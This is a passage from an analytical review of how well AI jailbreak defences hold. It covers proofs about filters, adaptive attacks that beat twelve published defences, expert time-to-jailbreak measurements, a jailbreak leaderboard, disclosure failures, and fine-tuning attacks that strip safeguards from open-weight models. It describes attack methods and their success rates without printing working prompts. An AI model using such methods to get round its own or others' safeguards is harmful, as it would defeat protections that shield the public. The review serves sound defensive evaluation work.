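In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Language models use random digits to choose among likely next words, so a program can substitute these digits to produce a prompt that looks entirely innocent. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't distinguish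 the prompt from an ordinary one.

No ordinary chatbot looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had considered an unlikely special case. The theft is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the weakness in their model likely.

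The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a fast filter without access to a model's internals can protect every model. It does not settle whether such filters can protect the models that companies sell. It also does not directly apply to Anthropic's newest classifiers, which begin by reading the main model's activations. A second theorem covers filters on the model's answers, including those that use more computation than the model. It assumes that the harm in an answer is too hard to compute, as it might be for a complex business plan whose effects appear only when someone carries it out.

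Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence, so safety has to come from inside the model. This result weakens the case for patching filters and, if anything, strengthens the case for retraining, so it doesn't support scepticism about internal safeguards.

The most widely publicised proof is the least convincing. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev treats a model's guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof. For a forbidden prompt x, he considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". Adding harmless padding to a forbidden prompt produces another, so there are infinitely many of them. Only finitely many programs are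 of length n or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, then print the prompt. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for the rest, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. It would therefore print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

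The proof therefore shows that there is a true statement the checker can't verify, but that statement is about the length of computer programs. A filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, and the theorem would still apply to it. Vassilev states that some prompts will evade any policy, but he doesn't derive this from the theorem. NIST, the US standards institute where he works, nevertheless announced in June 2026 that the proof implies there will always be a prompt that makes a model disregard its rules.

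That claim may well be true for a less formal reason. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that models learn from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. No model generalises perfectly, so models will always misclassify some requests.

None of this shows that an attack is easy to find. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁴⁰ possible sequences of 60 words. One of them may defeat a given safeguard, but an attacker still has to find it. Vassilev stresses that his proof includes no method for doing so.

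### What the model can't see

*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that safety depends on context the model may not have. This problem arises even without clever prompts. An email asking staff to renew their passwords is routine if the company's IT department sends it and fraud if a thief sends the same text. A model asked to write the email can't tell which it is, and no training can supply a fact that isn't in the request. An attacker can also split a harmful project into innocent parts, ask for them in separate conversations or from different companies' models, and assemble the answers privately.

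Some evidence suggests that real attackers take advantage of this. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* describes how Cisco Talos, a security research group, analyzed prompts recovered from attackers' computers. Talos found that the attackers usually claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated tricks. Security testers make the same claim truthfully, so a model that stopped accepting it would refuse them as well.

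The Fable 5 bypass raised the same difficulty. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report, told The Atlantic that Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it (quoted in Willison, 2026). She called this "the model working as intended". While the model was unavailable, she argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defensive work.

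By Anthropic's account, the later patch stops the reported technique almost every time, so Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether a filter could work but right that it would interfere with ordinary coding.

Siddiqui and colleagues offer a partial answer: hard limits that hold in every context. Nobody could get detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal, whatever reason they gave. Such limits suit requests that hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make. They work less well for the underlying knowledge, because vaccine researchers also need virology. Like data filtering, they are of little use in programming.

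### Controls outside the model

If the missing facts concern the user, someone other than the model has to check them. The sceptics' proposals fall into four groups.

| Control | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The provider checks who users are before giving them the strongest abilities | Honest users have to wait, and some never qualify |
| Monitoring of accounts | The provider can connect requests that look harmless separately | It can't see other companies' models or private copies |
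| Limits on release | Fewer people can reach the model or its weights | The benefit shrinks once a comparable model is freely available |
| Stronger defences in society | Targets become harder to damage, whatever model the attacker has | The work is slow, and some harms are very hard to defend against |

Monitoring matters because attackers rarely stop after one attempt. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, argues that developers should measure security over a campaign of attempts. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that closes the account after 100 attempts cuts this to about 10%. Monitoring works better together with identity checks because the attacker can open another account.

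Anthropic already vets some users through its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI does so through Trusted Access for Cyber. The Context (2026) describes these as two versions of the same scheme. It objects that attackers don't apply for permission but use an unguarded open model or reword their requests, while defenders who follow the rules have to wait or accept a weaker model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris adds that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos 5.

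These objections are strongest when attackers have an equally good alternative. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the experts who signed the open letter supporting Anthropic said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the reported findings. If so, restricting Fable 5 alone would mainly have inconvenienced defenders. Vetting makes more sense for an ability that only one or two closed models have, though other models may soon gain it too.

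Strengthening the targets avoids this problem, because repaired software resists attacks whatever model the attacker uses. CNAS recommends that the US government help secure likely targets when a jailbreak gives more people the means to carry out cyberattacks. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, thinks any solution will involve using AI for defence. This is also an argument against strict filters, since defenders need capable models to find and repair flaws before attackers do.

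### The comparison with software security

Goertzel reports that the US government offered to let Fable 5 return if Anthropic made it impossible to jailbreak. He argues that nobody can rule out every abuse, just as nobody can make a house impossible to burgle. Goertzel develops a rival, open approach to AI, so he has an interest in the dispute, but CNAS also expects jailbreaks to continue and wants officials to judge each one by how much danger it creates.

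Supporters of safeguards can agree with all of this and still point out that companies benefit from fixing flaws in ordinary software, which has never been free of them. Vassilev told NIST that finding and using unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state. For AI, he recommends constant testing, frequent updates and quick recovery, so that new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly argue that removing dangerous abilities is useful even when the removal is imperfect, because most realistic attackers have limited money and no access to the training data.

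Making a safeguard harder to defeat does most to stop people without much skill. Schneier recalls that in 1998 members of the hacker group L0pht, who had real expertise, told Congress they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. "Script kiddies" relied on tools that others had written, and the number of potential attackers grew as those tools spread. An AI model without safeguards could be another such tool. A safeguard that an expert can defeat may still stop beginners, at least until the expert publishes the method. Moussouris wants to abolish only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders and add heavily to computing costs.

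The comparison with software patching holds best for closed models, because their providers can update every user's version at once. Even in closed models, a jailbreak is harder to fix than most software bugs. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code and correct them, but a model takes almost any text as input, and people can phrase the same request in countless ways.

The comparison with software patching largely fails for open-weight models. The people at risk from a flaw in ordinary software are usually the ones running it, so they have good reason to install a fix. But an attacker who misuses an open-weight model runs the vulnerable copy and has a strong reason to keep it.

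Goertzel notes that a company can detect a break-in, repair the flaw and be harder to attack the next time, but nobody can patch a pathogen after its release. Making attacks harder still lowers the chance that anyone succeeds. But software companies have improved their defences largely by learning from successful attacks, and the first successful attack with a biological weapon could be catastrophic.

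## How long fixes hold against attackers who can only send prompts

Fixes should last longest against attackers who can only send prompts, because these attackers have to get past every safeguard the provider runs, and the provider can change any of them overnight. Patches stopped nearly all repeats of the attack that led to them in experiments by Peng and colleagues and, by Anthropic's account, in the case of Fable 5. There is disagreement about how well fixes hold against attacks the developer has not seen. Published tests are often a poor guide to this, because many use a fixed list of attacks that were already public when the developer built the defence.

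### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences, tailoring the attacks to each defence's design. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The attacks were all of a known kind, in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores how well they work, keeps the best and revises them. One used the model's gradients, another trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, a third evolved prompts over many generations, and the fourth relied on more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat it. They also checked the successes by hand, which was sensible because automated judges often mistake useless answers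 for harmful ones.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack tested | Success rate once attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt-based | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt-based | RPO | Jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Trained | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Trained | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
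| Trained | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret check | MELON | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Prompt-based defences add text around the user's request without changing the model. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On a fixed list of attacks, they kept the success rate as low as 1%. Human competitors then found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. RPO adds text optimised by computer against earlier jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that beat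 these defences and the kinds that beat an undefended model. Added text seems to give almost no protection against persistent attackers.

The trained defences did no better, which is more surprising because their designers had changed the weights. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on the fixed list to 96%. Circuit breakers had held the average success rate to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B in their designers' own tests, but the trained attacker succeeded every time. The researchers compare this to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. In that work, only training that searched for new attacks as it went along gave real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

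OpenAI's GPT-Red and other self-play methods do search in this way, so the failure of the three trained defences doesn't show that they would fail too. But Data Sentinel's failure suggests they might. It tells a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of an injection. Its designers had fine-tuned the detector against simulated attackers that adapt, and it still failed in every case.

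Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Many of the prompts that got past them looked innocent out of context, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. The automated attack could see each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, which customers rarely can. But human competitors with limited feedback still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against unskilled attackers.

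These results are strong evidence against trusting fixed tests, but weaker evidence about how long a safeguard lasts. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. They tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks, and none of the filters was comparable to Anthropic's layered classifiers.

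People are also still better than programs at finding prompts that get past fixes. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors as a group succeeded on all of them. A developer who tests a fix only with automated attacks will probably overestimate how well it works.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its published results for two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the first took ten minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours, a 40-fold difference. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse, and they worked about equally well once found.

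The experts spent most of the ten minutes on the first model applying an attack that was already public. They had to invent an attack for the second model, and that research took up the seven hours.

A simple model shows why this affects the interpretation. Suppose a model has m flaws, an expert is equally likely to come across any of them at any moment, and a fix closes k of them. The expected time to find the first flaw then grows by a factor of

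m / (m − k)

If a model has 20 flaws that are equally hard to find, closing one adds about 5% to the expected time to find a flaw, and closing ten doubles it. On the same assumption, a 40-fold increase would mean closing 39 of every 40 flaws. But real flaws are not equally hard to find, and attackers don't have to search for one that is already public. Closing that single flaw could raise the time from minutes to hours while leaving all the others open. The second developer made the model harder to break, but the record doesn't show that it closed most of the flaws.

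Comparisons within one model are more informative. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, the researcher Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's weights and general ability were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the gap. Davies attributes it to the developer's investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. AISI's report adds that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one category of misuse, and that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend without annoying customers.

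The gap explains a good deal of public confusion about jailbreaks. A developer can truthfully report that its model withstood days of attempts to get help with biological weapons, and a user can post an easy jailbreak on another subject the same day. Resistance also varies by company, and when Davies compared recent models, some took about half an hour to break and others about five hours.

AISI found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, though many people had expected more intelligent models to see through disguised requests. Using data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, AISI compared each model's score on a test of graduate-level science with its resistance to attack. Differences in science scores accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that the trend is slightly positive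 but far too weak to explain a 40-fold change, and he concedes that the science test is a flawed measure of ability. More capable models could even be easier to attack, for instance if they understand a language or a code that a weaker monitoring model does not.

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented an automated attack that had found universal jailbreaks that got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which then developed countermeasures. By February 2026, AISI had jailbroken every model it had tested.

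Expert hours are an imperfect measure. AISI has published times for only a few models, without naming them, and its staff have been getting better at attacking models. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks. Safeguards might therefore have improved even if the time to break a model stayed the same from year to year. The times also apply only to specialists, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

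The institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and likely targets can use that time to prepare. The institute doesn't claim that such delays can prevent misuse altogether.

### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard lets readers compare companies because Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on each company's leading model in June and July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations, spread evenly over the main types of attack, and another 500 that an experienced tester put together by hand.

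The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Each combination was first tested on eight requests in each domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 new ones, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination had to succeed on 54 of the 72 requests (75%) to count as a universal jailbreak.

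| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

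Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The $58 estimate therefore overstates the difficulty for experienced attackers. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $24.

The zeros need more careful reading. If a share p of all the combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be

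(1 − p)^1000

For p = 0.3%, this is about 5%. The random search therefore can't confidently rule out a rate slightly below 0.3%, which would mean hundreds of thousands of working combinations in a pool of 100 million. The expert's 500 failures make so high a rate less likely but don't rule it out.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest models, to help with cyberattacks. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, also co-wrote the leaderboard, so he presumably sees no contradiction between the two results. The leaderboard tested only attacks that are fixed in advance. It left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, the kind that beat the 12 defences. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models,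 but would have been too expensive to run on this scale.

The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have helped anyone build a weapon. In a sample reviewed by humans, their automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The models were so far apart that none of these problems is big enough to overturn the ranking.

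Timm and colleagues also tested some earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so whatever Anthropic and OpenAI had done carried over to their next releases. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biology against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI seems to have blocked the biology jailbreaks without making the model harder to break in general, though the leaderboard doesn't establish what the company changed.

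### How long reported flaws stay open

Developers can't fix jailbreaks they don't know about, and people who find jailbreaks often have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to do so. Both companies run bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, which researchers must apply to join. Participants sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, and Anthropic's agreement applies even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

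In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address and attached evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. His account doesn't show how long the jailbreak kept working, but a company that doesn't answer such a report is unlikely to patch jailbreaks quickly.

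Google asks people to report jailbreaks with the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method of attack. It defends its approach by arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as the experiments on rapid patching suggest. Google may be right that the underlying weakness takes years to fix, but that is a poor reason not to collect examples.

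The two critics suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part, because a victim's lawyers could later use a company's record of a danger as evidence. The critics don't show that this fear has affected any particular case. They also have an interest in the matter, since they want companies to fund an independent body to collect and grade reports, and FAR.AI works in this field. But their factual complaints are specific enough that the companies could try to rebut them.

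After the government's order against Fable 5, Anthropic opened a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish the finding once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports and has no equivalent channel for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

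No company publishes figures on how long it takes to fix a jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither governments nor the public can see how quickly repairs are made. The available evidence therefore comes from individual cases. Anthropic repaired the Fable 5 bypass within 19 days, but under a government order that had taken its best models off the market. A less prominent flaw may have been handled very differently.

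In July 2026, David Kuszmar claimed in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026) that he had found several flaws that let him bypass the safeguards of nearly all the major language models. In December, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr published a report, *Anthropic* (2026), containing a complaint that links to his article and evidently comes from him. According to the report, he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Anthropic's Claude. He told the company, which marked them as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he retried one, which he calls Inception, and the same prompts still worked.

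The CERT Coordination Center, which has collected reports of software flaws and arranged repairs since 1988, published a notice about the technique more than a year before the July article. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits Kuszmar with reporting Inception and lists eight services that it affected, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Almost the same wording worked on all of them. The center notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others on 6 March 2025 and published the notice on 25 April.

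If the complaint is accurate, a known set of prompts worked on Claude about 21 months after Anthropic first heard of the technique. That would be a clear failure of patching in practice, because blocking the exact wording of an old attack is the easiest kind of patch. Kuszmar thinks even a basic blocklist would have been enough.

But the evidence is thin. It comes second-hand from the person making the complaint, with no reply from Anthropic. It is unclear which version of Claude he tested or how dangerous the answers were. The examples from his July work included petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment, and Anthropic's strongest filters cover only some of these subjects. The CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreaks, on their own, as low severity.

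It is also unclear whether the flaw stayed open the whole time. The notice says that various vendors changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it gives no dates and lists Anthropic's status as unknown. Anthropic may never have closed the flaw, or it may have closed it and then released a new model or filter that reintroduced it. In the second case, the original patch could have been good, and the mistake would have been failing to rerun old attacks on each new release.

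Inception also shows how much fixes depend on coordination between companies. A flaw shared by eight services needs eight repairs, and an attacker blocked by one company can move on to another. The bounty programmes make coordination harder because their confidentiality terms leave it unclear whether a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one company may warn others.

### Which fixes deserve the credit

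The best-protected models have become harder to break with prompts. AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues emphasise the layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI have refined since 2025. Neither group can say how much each fix contributed, because the companies introduced several over the same period and outsiders can test only the finished product.

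The evidence is strongest for layered classifiers. In Anthropic's own experiments, adding them to an otherwise unchanged model stopped most automated attacks. The gap that AISI found between biology and other subjects is consistent with this, because developers often aim their classifiers at biology. But the gap isn't proof, because the same developers may also have trained the model harder on biological requests and repaired flaws there sooner.

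Patches stop known attacks and some close variations. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked widely circulated wording, so they reworked published methods instead of copying the prompts. The reworked versions did very well against Grok and Gemini. This suggests that blocking an attack's wording leaves the idea behind it usable, although nobody outside the companies knows which of the original prompts they had blocked.

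The evidence on retraining is better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 made real progress against types of injection that OpenAI had kept out of its training. But OpenAI ran that test itself, and academic defences that relied on training failed when outsiders attacked them. For requests for dangerous knowledge, no comparable test has separated the effect of retraining from that of the filters around the model.

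A developer could settle much of this with a controlled experiment. It would take the original weights of one model and a retrained version, and run each with no filter, with a fixed filter, and with a filter that it updates after every successful attack. Expert teams of similar skill would attack these six versions without knowing which one they had, and the organisers would record the time to the first universal jailbreak.

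The effect of retraining would then be a ratio:

median time to break the retrained model / median time to break the original model

with the same filter on both. Comparing the unchanged filter with no filter would give the effect of the classifier in the same way.

Testing a patch requires a second round of attacks. Once a team broke a version with the updated filter, the developer would have a day to repair it, and then a new team that had never seen the first attack would start work. If the new team needed about as long as the first, the patch probably stopped little beyond the original attack, but if it needed ten times as long, the patch probably blocked a whole class of attacks. The original team should also try again, because it knows what the developer has just fixed and can design its next attack around that.

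All six versions would have to refuse about the same share of harmless requests. Otherwise the strictest version would look the most secure, as Anthropic's overcautious early prototype did. The teams should also attack at least one subject that the fixes don't target, to find out whether the protection extends to it.

With five teams on each version and a limit of 40 hours per team, the first round would take at most 1,200 hours. Anthropic's testers spent more than that on the latest version of its classifiers alone. The main obstacle is access, because only the developer can switch its safeguards off one at a time. AISI already works with the leading companies to test models, so it could readily supply the teams.

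## How long protection holds against attackers who have the weights

Only protection built into the weights can help against someone who has them. The RepNoise and TAR papers reported that their hardened models withstood most fine-tuning attacks, but each method's designers chose the attacks. A real attacker can repeat an attack, change its settings, switch to other data or train for longer, and researchers disagree about how much protection remains after that.

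### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, started with the weights published by the designers of RepNoise and TAR. For RepNoise, they also kept the designers' code, data, settings and scoring, and changed only the order of the harmful examples. The original code presented these examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. Without shuffling, they got the published scores. With shuffling, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one at two of the three learning rates.

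They repeated three attacks on TAR in the same way. TAR's designers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the best of five runs, each attack raised the score above 60%.

An attacker can discard failed runs, so a defence that stops most runs may give little protection. If one run in three succeeds, an attacker who makes five runs has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

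Rosati and colleagues had noticed the same problem with RepNoise. The defence withstood three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), but failed after one pass with another seed at the same learning rate. Because the method was so sensitive to the seed, they used a standard one throughout their main results and gave no averages over seeds.

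The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training programs with a widely used one, and RepNoise then did no better than the undefended model. A small change to the training schedule had a similar effect on TAR. TAR's protection seemed to depend on the first few updates being so large that they damaged the model. Ordinary methods of keeping training stable prevent this damage, so a competent engineer might get past TAR without knowing it was there.

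The results with harmless data cast doubt on whether RepNoise and TAR had removed harmful knowledge from the model. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to give harmful answers. TAR's biology score largely recovered after training on material that its designers wanted the model to retain, which contained none of the restricted knowledge. Harmless text can't teach a model restricted knowledge, so the model must still have had it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, did not recover after training on Wikipedia.

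Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging over attacks. The first version of the TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two trained a small add-on instead of the whole model, and both largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model's score at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the mean would be about 28%, which would look like success even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

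In that first version, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They now claim resistance to hundreds, and they repeat each attack with three seeds, but they still report averages. Some of their test attacks had also broken earlier versions of TAR, so the final version may do better against these than against attacks its designers never tried.

Qi and colleagues examined only two methods, and they accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. They want designers to make narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 safe is certified to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though the safe will eventually open.

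### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom in TamperBench. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, against nine kinds of tampering. Two of the nine simulate honest users who train on harmless data. An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all. The result for each pairing was the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials that stayed within the benchmark's 10% limit on lost ability.

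Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the ability test, down from 59%.

The limit on lost ability is somewhat imprecise because the ability test had only 560 questions. If a model answers 45% of them correctly, its score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the permitted loss is only 4.5 points. Choosing the highest of 360 scores for each model also favours runs that scored well by chance. Neither problem is large enough to explain scores above 0.74 on every model.

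TAR did best of the five hardened models. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, from 0.88 for ordinary Llama 3 8B, but before any attack it scored about 18% on the ability test, compared with about 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The defence reduced the model's ability score by about 60%, while the benchmark allows an attack to reduce it by only 10%. Few attackers or customers would want a model that had lost this much ability.

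TamperBench's results are a less serious setback for TAR than those of Qi and colleagues. TamperBench measures refusals, where TAR's designers had reported only a small gain, while Qi and colleagues tested TAR's main purpose, restricting dangerous knowledge.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' ability scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

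Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object to looking only at the end of an attack, since a model that holds for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50. They measured safety and ability every 100 steps over 500 steps of fine-tuning, and combined them as

tamper resistance = average over the attack of (safety × ability)

where safety is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong. TAR came last of 11 models. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average ability 0.144.

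The safety figure means the model got only 8.3% of the biology questions right, when guessing on four-option questions would score 25%. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would do better, so TAR was probably failing to give usable answers. The formula is a reasonable measure of how useful a model remains, but it is unfair to self-destructing defences such as SEAM because it penalises all loss of ability, including the collapse they are supposed to cause under attack.

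### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether a properly built defence still holds if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run had three passes through the data and 3,375 updates. They also attacked the undefended models the same way and saved 21 versions of each model during training.

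Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, though some rises were very small (the range was 0.022 to 0.520). The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences had made almost no difference after three passes. The six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

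Results varied a good deal on the other models. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

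In the first run, the attack made the model more harmful and more capable, perhaps because it undid some damage from the defence. CTRAP is supposed to make harmful training ruin the model, but Zephyr lost only about 7 points of ability while becoming far more harmful. With VAA, harmful training came closer to ruining Qwen3, although VAA's designers intended it to keep the model safe.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, with harmfulness staying low at all three learning rates. But the protected model began with an ability score of 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary Zephyr. StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague or unconvincing answers, so a damaged model can get a low harmfulness score without being protected. To test this, one could lower an undefended Zephyr's ability to the same level by some unrelated means and then attack it. If its harmfulness also stayed near zero, the lost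 ability would explain VAA's result.

Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They used one seed per run, one harmful dataset and one training objective, and the three learning rates are different attacks rather than repetitions. They chose the settings of four defences partly with the same 600 questions that they later used to measure ability. They did not test any method that tries to remove information, as RepNoise does. They also trained for only three passes, and VAA on Zephyr might not survive a longer attack. Most of these limits make the attacker weaker than a real one, who could also change the data and settings. The single seed, however, could have made any one defence look better or worse than it is.

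### Why hardening tends to delay an attack

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, give a mathematical account of the delay. Let θ* be the weights at which the harmful loss is lowest, and let κ, the condition number, be the ratio of the loss's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. If the loss is shaped like a simple bowl and the attacker takes steps of a suitable fixed size, then after t steps

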